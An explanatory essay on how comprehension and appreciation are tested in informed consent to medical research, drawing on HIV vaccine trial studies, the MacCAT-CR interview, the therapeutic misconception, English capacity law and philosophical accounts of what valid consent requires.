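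People can give correct answers that mean little to them. *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent*, a 1983 review of consent research by Meisel and Roth, cites interviews that Leonard, Chase and Childs conducted with parents who had received genetic counselling. The interviewers reported that many parents who answered correctly did not understand their own answers, and that others admitted that they did not understand theirs. The review also cites a researcher who found that participants sometimes knew the terms but had little idea what they meant.

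### The same people, questioned in four ways

In 2006, Graham Lindegger and colleagues published a comparison of four ways to test people preparing for HIV vaccine trials in South Africa. According to *HIV vaccine trials*, a report from the HIV news service aidsmap, six of the 59 participants were already in a vaccine trial and the other 53 might later join one. Nearly all the participants had finished high school, and all had attended information sessions.

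The researchers chose seven topics with the help of trial staff and community representatives. Five apply to many kinds of trial: the trial's aims, who may join, methods such as randomisation and placebos, compensation for injury, and the right to withdraw. The other two are risks particular to HIV vaccine trials. A vaccine may trigger antibodies that make someone without HIV test positive later. Participants may also take more risks because they feel protected when they are not.

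Each participant went through all four methods:

- **Self-report:** Participants rated their understanding of each topic as "little/no understanding" or "good enough".
- **Checklist:** They judged three true-or-false statements about each topic.
- **Vignettes:** They heard short stories about fictional participants, such as a woman who wanted to leave a trial, and said what they thought would or should happen.
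- **Narratives:** They answered standard questions as if they were describing the trial to a friend.

The share of participants whose overall understanding was "good enough" was 86% by self-report, 82% by checklist, 69% by narrative and 67% by vignette. The methods gave significantly different results on five of the seven topics.

One participant passed the checklist on placebos but said in the narrative, "I cannot differentiate between a placebo and the vaccine", and added that both clearly protect. This belief could be dangerous because it might lead someone to stop using condoms after receiving a placebo. Another participant passed the checklist on false-positive tests but said that such a result would mean the woman had not been faithful.

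The two participants' answers are better evidence against the checklist than the percentages are. The percentages depend on the pass mark the researchers set for each method, and the pass marks may not have been equally strict. Someone guessing at three true-or-false statements will get all three right one time in eight, and at least two right half the time, so a lenient pass mark on the checklist could produce much of the gap between the checklist and the narrative. The two participants' answers don't depend on a pass mark, although they can't show how common such errors were.

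A participant's answer to a vignette may reflect their moral views rather than their understanding. For example, a participant may say that a woman who wants to leave a trial should stay because the staff are relying on her. The participant may not know that she has a right to withdraw, or may know it and think she would be wrong to use it. A scorer can't tell which without asking another question.

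The Tanzanian researchers note that people in poor areas may know that refusing to join a trial is not supposed to affect their medical care, yet have good reason to doubt this if the trial's clinic is better than any other they can use. If their answer reflects that doubt, a scorer who compares it with the consent form will mark it wrong, even though they know the rule.

### The concept that participants could not explain

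Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, piloted a questionnaire about a hypothetical trial with 35 adults at two research centres in southern Africa. They compared closed-ended and open-ended questions on four difficult concepts: false-positive tests, a false sense of security, the need for contraception, and the possibility that a vaccine might make infection more likely.

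On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the closed-ended questions ranged from 0.73 for contraception to 0.84 for false-positive tests. On the open-ended questions the order was reversed, from 0.4 for false-positive tests to 0.6 for contraception. A team that had only the closed-ended scores might have spent the least time explaining false-positive tests, the concept participants had the most trouble explaining.

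Guessing could explain the whole gap between closed-ended and open-ended scores for contraception, but only about a third of the gap for false-positive tests. Correcting for guessing lowers the closed-ended score for contraception to 0.46, which is below the open-ended score of 0.6. The same correction lowers the closed-ended score for false-positive tests from 0.84 to 0.68, still far above the open-ended score of 0.4. Participants may have recognised the right statements about false positives without being able to explain why they were right, or the open-ended question may have been harder to answer well.

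The two formats also agreed poorly about which participants understood each concept. The correlations were 0.38 for the false sense of security and 0.39 for increased susceptibility. Those for the other two concepts were too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. The correlation for total scores was higher, at 0.62. A total is more reliable than a score on one concept because the luck in separate answers partly cancels out. A true-or-false quiz may therefore be reasonably good at finding the people who need more help but poor at showing what they need help with.

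Lindegger and colleagues concluded that the open-ended questions assessed understanding better and that the closed-ended ones gave inflated scores. They may be right, but confusing questions or strict marking could also explain the lower scores on the open-ended questions. Researchers would need an independent sign of understanding to tell which explanation is correct. For example, they could check whether people who fail the narrative on false-positive tests are later more alarmed by a false positive than people who pass it.

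### Knowing the facts and drawing the conclusion

Respondents in the Toronto study scored about 90% on factual questions, or about 80% after correction for guessing. Yet most could not work out whether they themselves were eligible for the registry, which was for people with juvenile idiopathic arthritis. Chan and colleagues had invited anyone with an appointment at the rheumatology clinic, and only 20 of the 76 patients in the study had the disease.

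One question is weak evidence, but psychologists have found a similar failure among people with medical training. *Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit* (Wilhelms and Reyna, 2013) describes an experiment in which physicians and other health professionals considered a disease that affects 10% of a population. The test correctly identifies 80% of people who have the disease and 80% of those who do not. The researchers explained these terms, then asked whether the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease was closer to 30% or 70%.

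In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 80 of them test positive. Of the 900 others, 180 also test positive. So only 80 of the 260 people who test positive, or about 31%, have the disease. Only 31% of the physicians chose the right answer, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and high-school students did about as well.

The physicians had every fact they needed. They would probably have scored very well on a quiz that asked them to repeat how common the disease was and how accurate the test was. The quiz would have missed their error, which lay in how they combined the figures. Wilhelms and Reyna say that a grid with one square for each person reduced mistakes of this kind more than a calculator did.

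### When a low score underrates a person

Open-ended questions avoid most of the problems with guessing, but they can unfairly mark people down for not mentioning things they know. In the Tanzanian study, the open-ended group did worst on the trial's possible benefits, averaging 3.6 points out of 8, compared with 6.6 in the true-or-false group. The interviewer asked each woman what the benefits were, followed up with a few general prompts, and gave one point for each of eight items she mentioned. A woman who named only free condoms and HIV testing would score 2, even if she also knew about the free contraception but didn't think it worth listing. The true-or-false group had a separate statement to remind them of each item.

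The researchers add that some women may have held back because of norms about how women should speak. Open-ended tests can underestimate what people know, because people say less than they know for many reasons.

In the 2012 pilot, open-ended scores followed years of schooling more closely than closed-ended scores did, for every concept except contraception. People with more schooling may have understood the trial better, with only the open-ended questions sensitive enough to detect it. Or they may have been better at explaining, which could also be why high scores on the Deaconess test went with large vocabularies. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. A task that requires little talking could help, such as sorting pictures of fictional patients into those who would and would not receive the new drug.

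Scores on the open-ended test in Tanzania also varied more, from 3 to 38 points, compared with 23 to 39 on the true-or-false test. The researchers interpret this as a sign of lower reliability, but the open-ended test may instead have been better at distinguishing levels of understanding. Random guessing raises true-or-false scores most for people who know least, which brings the scores closer together. Correcting for guessing would double the differences between the women's true-or-false scores, making them vary nearly as much as the open-ended scores.

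Open interviews also depend more on the person who scores the answers. In Tanzania, the interviewer decided whether a woman had mentioned each point, so a tired or generous interviewer could change her result. Meisel and Roth accept that open interviews are more subjective and therefore less reliable, but think they are probably more valid. Training the scorers and giving them detailed criteria can make scoring more consistent, but this takes time and money. The interviews also take up participants' time with things they already understand. A sensible compromise is to use closed-ended questions for most of the form and ask participants to explain the few points where a mistake could do serious harm, such as whether a placebo protects against HIV.

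Delay makes recall tests even harder to pass. Meisel and Roth consider later memory at best marginally relevant to whether consent was informed, and they point out that none of the recall studies they reviewed had a comparison group. Everyone forgets, so without such a group a researcher can't tell whether patients remember more or less than other people would.

This defence has limits. Meisel and Roth doubt that a person has understood an explanation if they cannot remember it long enough to repeat it. They also cite work by Taub and colleagues on older people with very small vocabularies, whose poor memory for consent information seemed to result from poor comprehension. For those people, a low recall score may have correctly indicated poor understanding.

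### Forgetting the figures and keeping the point

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which helps explain why forgetting some things matters much less than forgetting others. According to the theory, people form two kinds of memory from the same information at the same time: a verbatim memory of the exact words or numbers, which fades quickly, and a gist memory of the bottom-line meaning, which lasts longer. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* illustrates this with a farmer who has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. Someone told this may soon forget the numbers but still remember that there are more cows than dogs.

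Wilhelms and Reyna apply the distinction to consent, citing *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk* (Reyna and Hamilton, 2001). They imagine an operation, such as surgery to clear an artery in the neck, with a 2% chance of life-threatening complications. One patient later remembers the risk as 0% and another remembers it as 10%. The first patient is off by only two percentage points, rather than eight, but believes the operation is safe, while the second knows that it could kill. A test that gives credit for numerical accuracy would score the first patient higher, even though the second better understands the danger, and a test that accepts only "2%" would fail them both.

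Wilhelms and Reyna write that even people who are good with numbers tend to decide using simple categories, such as good or bad, or low, medium or high risk. If so, a test of exact figures may measure something that patients barely used in making their decision. Wilhelms and Reyna conclude that getting the gist is the essential element of informed consent. The psychology supports only part of that conclusion, because evidence about how people decide can't establish what they ought to know beforehand.

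The gist that "there is some risk" is also too vague for some decisions. It is true of both a 2% risk and a 10% risk, but a patient might reasonably accept the operation at 2% and refuse it at 10%. The patient who remembers 10% has understood the most important thing about the operation but could still make the wrong choice by her own standards.

The gist that people remember can also be false. The South African participant who thought that both the placebo and the vaccine protect had a clear gist in mind, and would probably have kept it after forgetting the form's wording. This kind of error deserves more attention from testers than a forgotten percentage.

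Researchers can test gist with a closed-ended question. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* describes one in which respondents rate the overall risk of a flu vaccine to themselves as none, low, medium or high. Respondents can guess, but they don't need to remember any figures to answer well.

Deciding which answers to count as correct is harder. A surgeon might call a 2% risk of life-threatening complications from an operation low, while a patient who could take tablets instead might call it high, and both could have the facts right. Questions that ask for a comparison avoid some of this difficulty. If the researcher asks which treatment is more likely to kill the patient within a month, the evidence may support a definite answer, and the patient can give it without remembering any numbers.

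## Appreciation: seeing that the facts apply to oneself

A patient can know which of two operations is more dangerous and still believe that the danger applies only to other people. A quiz about the operations will rarely detect this belief, because the patient may answer every question correctly. People who assess capacity look for it deliberately, mainly through interviews, because some patients with psychosis or dementia can repeat a diagnosis accurately while denying that it is theirs.

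### How the MacArthur interview works

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is an interview for people invited to join a study. A sister version, the MacCAT-T, covers consent to treatment. In the review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, the MacCAT-T was the most common measure, appearing in 22 articles.

The interviewer first describes the study to the participant, in wording the research team has prepared, and then asks questions about that description. If an answer is vague, she asks a follow-up question before scoring it. Interviewers need training because they have to judge each answer on the spot to know whether to ask more. They give 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a partly right answer and 0 for a wrong one, using criteria written beforehand. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes.

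| Ability | What the questions are about | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives (13 questions) | 0 to 26 |
| Appreciation | Whether the information applies to the participant (3 questions) | 0 to 6 |
| Reasoning | How the participant compares the options and their everyday consequences | 0 to 8 |

The interviewer also records whether the participant can state a choice. The study they discuss can be real or invented. For example, *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* used a hypothetical medication trial.

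The developers of the MacCAT-CR tried it with 26 women in Pittsburgh who had recurrent depression and had joined a trial of psychotherapy. They were to have weekly sessions for four to six months. Once stable, they would be randomly assigned to weekly, fortnightly or monthly sessions for the next two years. One appreciation question was whether the participant believed that, in the study, she would see her therapist as often as the therapist thought best for her.

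A good answer would be: "No, it goes by chance, so I could get once a month even if she thinks I need more." A poor one would be: "Yes. I know they draw lots, but she has seen how bad I get, and she won't let them put me on monthly." The second woman knows that the trial uses random assignment and would answer a quiz question about it correctly, but she mistakenly thinks she is an exception.

The women did well, averaging 23.3 out of 26 for understanding and 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. This could be because they measure different abilities, but it could also be because most of the scores were so high that they varied little.

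Many of the women earned only 1 point on the question about how often they would see their therapist. The researchers had told them that, for safety, a woman who got much worse on her assigned schedule would move to another arm of the study. Some took this to mean that doing badly *before* the draw could influence the draw. A woman who thought so had misunderstood the rule, but she may have correctly applied her mistaken version of it to herself. The appreciation score alone would not show this, so an interviewer would have to ask her to explain her answer.

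Better explanations seem to help more with understanding than with appreciation, though the evidence is thin. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies comparing electronic consent with paper. In one, by Jeste and colleagues, electronic consent significantly raised MacCAT-CR understanding scores among both outpatients and healthy people but made no significant difference to appreciation in either group. Appreciation has only seven possible scores, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

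A shortened interview can omit questions about appreciation. UCSF's *3-Item version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* has one question each on the purpose, risks and benefits of the study, all of which concern understanding.

### The therapeutic misconception

The woman who expects her therapist to overrule the draw has the therapeutic misconception. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term in 1982 after interviewing participants in several psychiatric studies, including a drug trial in which some people received a placebo. Many participants assumed that research, like ordinary care, aimed mainly to do what is best for each patient. Lidz and Appelbaum describe the misconception in *The therapeutic misconception* as a failure to appreciate how the demands of research differ from those of treatment.

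A person can still hold this belief after full disclosure. *Therapeutic misconception*, a working paper from the University of Massachusetts, suggests that one reason may be what people have learned to expect from doctors. This is plausible, because someone whose doctors have always chosen treatments for her benefit has much evidence for her belief and only a paragraph or two in the consent form against it.

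But some people with the misconception have never understood that chance will decide their treatment. A tester must therefore check that someone can state a fact before concluding that she knows it but does not apply it to herself.

The therapeutic misconception is also easy to confuse with misjudging the odds and with hoping. Suppose a trial gives every patient a fixed dose of a cancer drug that shrinks tumours in about 10 of every 100 patients.

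| What the participant believes | What it is | A question that would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| "My oncologist will adjust the dose to suit me." | Therapeutic misconception | Who decides your dose, and on what basis? |
| "The dose is fixed, and the drug works for 60 people in 100." | Misjudged odds, which bioethicists call therapeutic misestimation | Out of 100 patients like you, how many will the drug help? |
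| "The dose is fixed, it works for 10 in 100, and I hope to be one of them." | Hope, with no factual error | What do you expect to happen, and what do you hope for? |

Some answers don't fit neatly into any of these rows. A patient might say that the drug works for 10 people in 100 but put her own chance at 60%. She may think that statistics do not apply to her, which would be a failure of appreciation. Or she may have a reason to expect better odds, such as being much younger than most patients in the trial, or she may be using the number to express determination. The tester would have to ask her why she chose 60%.

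People's reasons for joining a trial are weak evidence of the misconception. In Pittsburgh, 80% of the women said they had joined to get help with their depression, and about a third gave no other reason. The researchers thought this might show that some women did not distinguish research from ordinary care. However, the trial offered free therapy at a well-known centre, and a woman could want that while knowing that her schedule would be assigned at random.

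Researchers have tried several ways to measure and correct the misconception. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* describes a true-or-false scale given to 87 patients, but acknowledges that the best way to assess the misconception was unclear. In a randomised experiment from 2017, reported on PsychiatryOnline, an educational video reduced the misconception without making people less willing to join hypothetical trials. This is encouraging for researchers who fear that they will lose participants by being candid. It may also mean that the misconception was not what made most of these people willing, although agreeing to a hypothetical trial did not commit them to anything.

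### Acknowledging a situation and foreseeing what follows

Kupsch and colleagues examined 23 instruments and found that they measured appreciation in two ways, by whether people acknowledge their situation and by whether they anticipate consequences. The MacCAT-T uses the first.

Acknowledgement concerns how things are now. A man with a gangrenous foot who agrees that he has gangrene and that amputation could treat it has acknowledged everything the doctor told him. But he may not have thought about how he would reach his third-floor flat after the operation, or what another two weeks' delay could do to the leg. To foresee those things, he has to connect several facts, including some about his own life that no doctor has mentioned.

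The owner of the wholesale firm could have the same problem. She may accept that the AI agent acts for her firm, that its spending limit will rise and that the contracts it renews bind her, but wrongly expect the limit to rise by the same amount every month. Asking whether the terms apply to her would not reveal this error in working out what they lead to.

The MacCAT-CR includes some questions about consequences. In Pittsburgh, one of the appreciation questions was what would happen if the participant left the study, and the reasoning questions included the everyday effects of joining or declining. But these questions are mostly about immediate consequences. A participant can answer the question about leaving by saying that she would return to ordinary care, without considering how her answer might change after a year in the trial.

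Acknowledgement questions also require the person to have an illness to acknowledge. Kupsch and colleagues reviewed whether any of the instruments would work for people who request assisted suicide, which some countries allow even without an underlying illness. Six instruments covered all four abilities and could address the person's actual decision. The reviewers obtained five of these and concluded that none would work for such requests without limitations or changes.

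All five assume that a patient is choosing among treatments. The Competency Interview Schedule, for instance, is for psychiatric patients whose doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy, and one of its questions is whether the patient believes the staff expect them to stay in hospital. The Swiss U-Doc is more flexible, since assessors can adapt some of its questions directly to decisions outside medicine. Its form also includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest.

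Kupsch and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the underlying idea of capacity or only in the wording of the questions. The wording would be fairly easy to change. It is harder to decide what should replace acknowledgement of an illness when the person is not ill, and anyone adapting these interviews for business decisions would face the same difficulty.

### When the patient does not believe the doctor

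Critics can object that an appreciation test treats disagreement with the doctor as a deficit. Kim notes that appreciation implies a certain level of rational belief, such as believing the key points the doctor has laid out. Some instruments also measure distrust of medical staff as part of appreciation. In the Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment, for example, the interviewer asks whether the patient doubts that the treatment will work or has concerns about the doctors' intentions.

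Such doubts can be reasonable, because doctors make mistakes and a patient whom a hospital has treated badly has grounds for suspicion. The objection matters more because doctors have traditionally assessed capacity when a patient refuses what they recommend. Scoring doubt as a deficit therefore puts patients who refuse because they doubt the doctor at a disadvantage.

Elyn Saks and colleagues, who published the California Scale of Appreciation in 2002, defined appreciation as the absence of "patently false beliefs" that drive a person's view of a study. Under this definition, a man who thinks the pills contain transmitters lacks appreciation, but one who thinks the researchers are exaggerating the drug's benefits does not. The scale is an interview about a hypothetical study, with standard questions that concern only appreciation. Answers to the questions correlate well with one another,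 with an internal consistency between 0.83 and 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

This standard protects people who disagree with doctors, but it may miss ordinary mistakes. A participant who expects her doctor to bend the rules for her is wrong, though perhaps not patently so, because doctors sometimes do bend rules. Using a hypothetical study makes scores easier to compare, but it is also an awkward way to test appreciation, because a person who reasons sensibly about an imaginary trial may think differently about her own.

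English law has no separate requirement of appreciation. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person cannot make a decision if they are unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

The phrase "use or weigh" covers much of what American assessors call appreciation and reasoning. A patient convinced that a diagnosis is someone else's will not use it in deciding. But section 3 does not mention belief, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the test requires belief.

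ICLR's law report of the case (2024) describes a 19-year-old woman with a chronic degenerative disease that had no known cure. Her doctors recommended palliative care. She did not accept their prognosis and wanted to explore experimental treatment abroad, so the hospital trust asked the Court of Protection to declare that she lacked capacity to decide about her treatment. The judge made the declaration, although all the expert witnesses thought she had capacity. She died before the Court of Appeal gave its judgment.

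In *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh* (2024), the appeal judges held that the first judge had erred in law by treating the patient's disbelief as decisive, and had not given sufficient reasons for rejecting the experts' view. Wheeler's *Testing mental capacity*, a legal update for hospital staff, explains that the test of capacity does not specifically require belief. Disbelief "may, but not inevitably will" lead a court to find incapacity. Lady Justice King concluded that the patient had been entitled to her wish to "die trying to live".

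Under the judges' ruling, disbelief can still be relevant to capacity. A patient who rejects a medical consensus that others can verify objectively may be unable to understand the information or to use and weigh it. However, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) says that an assessor must not infer incapacity directly from apparent disbelief.

This answers the objection better than the California standard does, because it does not depend on how strange the belief is. It also gives the interviewer a practical question to ask, "Suppose the doctors are right. What would that mean for you?" A patient who answers that she would then probably die abroad, and would still rather go, has weighed the information without believing it. It is more concerning if she cannot consider the possibility at all. Somebody still has to judge whether the doctors' view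 is a real consensus, which may be debatable for a rare disease.

### What the English Act requires people to know about consequences

The Act is more explicit about consequences than many consent tests. The information relevant to a decision includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, and of failing to decide. The consequences of failing to decide are easy to overlook. A patient who postpones an operation may not think of that as a choice, although the disease will progress in the meantime.

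However, the person only needs to understand an explanation of the consequences in a form that suits them, such as simple language or pictures. Someone who could never have predicted a treatment's effects can therefore meet the requirement if a doctor explains those effects well and the person can use the explanation in deciding. This requirement is less demanding than a grasp of consequences, which includes seeing what would change if circumstances were different.

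The requirement to retain information is also modest. A person who can retain it only briefly may still have capacity, and the explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* say that they need to retain it long enough to make the decision. A quiz two weeks later, like the one the first QuIC patients took, could show only that someone had since forgotten the information, not that they had failed this requirement.

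Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to show that they lack it. No one may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, so a poor first score in an interview is a reason to explain again. Under section 2, failing to see the consequences counts as incapacity only if it results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy business owner who signs terms she has not thought through therefore has capacity in law.

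### How stable the scores are, and how far assessors agree

Two trained scorers usually agree on how to score an answer. Most of the research-consent instruments with published agreement figures reach 0.80 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores are less stable over time. By the end of 2004, researchers had published retest figures for only four of ten such instruments, and these ranged from −0.15 to 0.77. A negative figure means people who scored higher the first time tended, if anything, to score lower the second time.

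The −0.15 comes from the reasoning questions in the Pittsburgh study, which the women answered again after eight to ten weeks. The researchers suspected that the women had given shorter answers to questions they had heard before. The retest figure for appreciation was also low, at 0.36, but most scores were near the maximum, so losing a point was enough to change how the women ranked. The highest figure, 0.77, is for Part B of the QuIC, in which patients rate their own understanding. The most stable result may therefore not come from a test of what people know or appreciate.

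Another source of variation is that each research team writes its own disclosures and scoring criteria for the MacCAT-CR. At that time, nobody had published data on whether two teams would write equally demanding versions for the same study. A score of 4 for appreciation in one trial may therefore not indicate the same level of appreciation as a 4 in another.

Assessors disagree more when they must make a yes-or-no judgment from an interview. In a study that Kim led, five experienced psychiatrists watched videotaped interviews with 181 people who had Alzheimer's disease and judged whether each could consent to a drug trial. They were unanimous about 45% of the patients, split four to one over 33%, and split three to two over 23%.

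These figures allow a rough calculation of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. On average, two of the psychiatrists agreed about 73% of the patients. They judged patients capable about 42% of the time, so chance alone would have produced agreement on 51%:

kappa = (0.73 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.45

That is moderate agreement, but across the study, which also covered two other decisions, kappa ranged from 0.17 for the pair of psychiatrists who agreed least to 0.64 for the pair who agreed most. The researchers found that some psychiatrists were stricter than others, and that the same psychiatrist did not always reach the same verdict on seeing an interview again. A patient's legal power to decide could therefore depend on which doctor assessed them.

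Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty. When the 52 psychiatrists split 40% to 60% over the man with Alzheimer's disease, 38 of them chose "probably capable" or "probably not capable". Of the 14 who were definite, nine said he was capable and five said he was not. Forcing a yes or no makes two hesitant psychiatrists look further apart than they are. But uncertainty about individual patients can hardly explain why, in a survey of 30 Alzheimer's research centres that Kim cites, estimates of the share of participants who could consent ranged from 0% to 100%.

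Agreement between assessors can be much better. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients*, two interviewers saw each patient separately, one to seven days apart, and used the MacCAT-T to guide a yes-or-no judgement of capacity, with a kappa of 0.82. Sharing the same interview structure probably helped. Kappa also tends to be higher when a group contains many clear cases, and a psychiatric ward may have more of them than a group of people with mild or moderate dementia.

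The choice of pass mark can matter even more than the choice of assessor. The developers of the MacCAT-CR deliberately set no pass mark, because they meant the interview to support a judgement and not to replace it. Other researchers have published their own. *Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities* compares three of these, using the scores of 91 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The participants had heard about a hypothetical trial. Under *Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities* (2007), the failure rates were:

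| Standard | Abilities with a minimum score | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | Understanding | 8% |
| Intermediate | Understanding | 19% |
| Strictest | Understanding, appreciation and reasoning | 57% |

Nearly half of the participants, 45 people, passed the most lenient standard and failed the strictest. Of these, 27 scored too low on appreciation, and 18 of the 27 also scored too low on reasoning. A research team that applied only the most lenient standard would have accepted all 45. We cannot tell from these figures whether that would have been wrong, because each standard is a judgment about how much ability is enough.

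## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

Every pass mark on a consent test depends on a view about how much understanding consent requires. The published pass marks for the MacCAT-CR concern a person's abilities. A competent adult can have all of these abilities and still miss something important the doctor said, so philosophers have also asked which facts a person must have understood for consent to be valid.

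In this debate, consent is valid if it waives a right. Cutting into a patient's body normally violates the patient's rights, but valid consent makes it permissible. If the consent is invalid, the operation violates those rights, although the surgeon may be blameless if she had good reason to think the patient understood.

### The standard view

The main codes of research ethics and many bioethicists accept some version of this argument:

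1. Valid consent requires understanding what one authorises.
2. What one authorises includes its material risks and effects, meaning those that could reasonably affect the decision.
3. So consent without a grasp of those risks and effects is invalid.

The argument for requiring people to understand risks and effects is based on autonomy. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* describes autonomous authorisation as the basic meaning of informed consent. A patient who thinks a dangerous operation is harmless has hardly made an autonomous choice to run its risks. The view doesn't require complete knowledge. On the charitable reading in Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), a participant might need only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

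Even so, the standard view implies that invalid consent is common. Most of the cancer patients in the Boston QuIC survey did not recognise that their trial carried additional risks. If they were equally mistaken or unsure when they signed, their consent was invalid on this view. Yet hardly anyone has called for such trials to stop, so Millum and Bromwich suspect that few researchers really believe the standard view.

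They also describe a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who asked a panel of experts what people must understand before they join a biobank, a store of biological samples for research. A fact counted as essential if at least 70% of the panel agreed. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after a second explanation and a retest. For several facts, more than 30% of the panel were now unwilling to exclude people who had missed them, so those facts no longer had 70% agreement. The experts may have realised that their standard was too high, or they may have lowered it because so many people failed. Biobank research also carries little risk, and the experts might have kept their original standard for a drug trial.

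### The minimal account

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a person needs to understand only three things:

- that they are giving consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what they are consenting to, meaning how the rights between the two parties will change

The last of these needs explaining, because any act can be accurately described in many ways. A doctor could describe a blood test as "doing something to your body" or give the exact path of the needle. According to Millum and Bromwich, the right description covers whatever would violate the patient's rights if done without permission, here putting a needle into a vein and removing blood. If the patient thinks his doctor, an amateur artist, wants to "draw" his blood with a pencil, his agreement does not permit her to use a needle.

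In a case called First Sex, a man named Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time and finds it less magical than films had led him to expect. He did not know what it would feel like, but he knew how and where his partner would touch him. His right concerns that touching, so his consent is valid.

In a harder case, Big Needle, Vincent agrees to let Dr Al-Bishi put "a needle" into his arm to take a muscle sample. He imagines the thin hypodermic needle of a blood test, but the biopsy needs a gun needle, which is so wide that he would refuse if he knew. He could have looked at the equipment beforehand but did not. Millum and Bromwich say that whether his consent is valid depends on what he and Dr Al-Bishi each took the word "needle" to cover.

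| What Vincent took "needle" to mean | What Dr Al-Bishi meant | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | The gun needle |
| A hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

In each row, Vincent permits only what falls within both his meaning and hers. His mental picture does not determine his meaning. For example, someone who hears that a friend is waiting in her car may picture a red sports car, but he has not misunderstood her if the car is a white Mini.

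The rule is clear, but a tester would struggle to apply it. She would have to find out whether what Vincent means by "needle" includes much wider ones. Asking him would alert him to the gun needle, which he would then refuse. He would make a better decision, but she still wouldn't know what he had meant by his earlier yes.

In Misconceived Consent, the case most relevant to consent tests, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and agrees to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist has gone through the form with him, including the risks, and answered his questions. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised to hear of any, and says he is sure it's safe because she is a doctor. His consent was invalid on the standard view, but on the minimal account it was valid if he knew which procedures he was permitting and she had explained the risks properly.

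### Ignorance and concealment

Millum and Bromwich defend this conclusion with two variations on Miguel's case. In both, the vaccine has risks A, B, C and D, and Dr Llewellyn tells him only about A and B. In the first, nobody has discovered C or D yet. In the second, she knows about C and hides it from him. He understands the same facts in both, but his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. The difference must lie in her withholding C, because by doing so she took control of a decision that was his to make.

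On this account, a researcher must disclose information she has if she has reason to think it is relevant to the decision and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. The participant must have a fair chance to understand the information but doesn't have to understand it. In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) apply this to a 1963 experiment in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents called the injection a skin test for immunity and did not mention cancer. Bromwich and Millum regard this as a kind of fraud. They contrast it with the imaginary case of Dawn, an asthma patient who gets bored with a readable consent form after two minutes and signs anyway, but whose consent may still be valid.

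The argument refutes the claim that ignorance of a risk always invalidates consent, but it doesn't show that ignorance of a *disclosed* risk never does. A defender of the standard view could accept that concealment invalidates consent and add that a person must also understand the main known risks. Miguel's consent would then be invalid because he didn't understand A and B, whatever is true of C.

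Comprehension tests also have a use under the minimal account. Millum and Bromwich say that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep using explanations that they know people do not follow when better ones are available. If most participants got the risks wrong on a quiz, the researchers would have a reason to change the explanation, though the result would not show that any one participant's consent was invalid. If they kept using the same explanation, later participants' consent might be invalid.

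### When nobody can explain the risks

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, presents a case that is difficult for the minimal account. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter, and a medic who does not speak the refugee's language has three options:

- Moving the refugee now carries a 50% risk of paralysis.
- Waiting for engineers who could do it safely carries a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee.
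- Propping up the structure would crush the refugee's foot.

The medic can offer by gesture to move the refugee but can't convey anything else, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. On the minimal account, this consent looks valid, because the refugee knows what the medic will do and how to agree to it, and the medic has hidden nothing. Dougherty thinks it is not valid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must therefore do what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious, and cannot use the thumbs-up to justify the move. A thumbs-down might still matter, since refusing requires less understanding than consenting.

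Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires a grasp of the major risks and benefits and of the alternatives, but not of every lesser fact. If a researcher has properly disclosed minor side effects, a participant who chose not to read about them can take responsibility for not knowing. So can one who tried and failed to understand what the side effects are, as long as she knows roughly how likely and how bad they might be.

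Millum and Bromwich could reply that the refugee has waived the right not to be moved, and that the medic must still choose the best option because medics have a duty of care. Both explanations lead to the same advice for the medic, so it is hard to choose between them based on this case alone.

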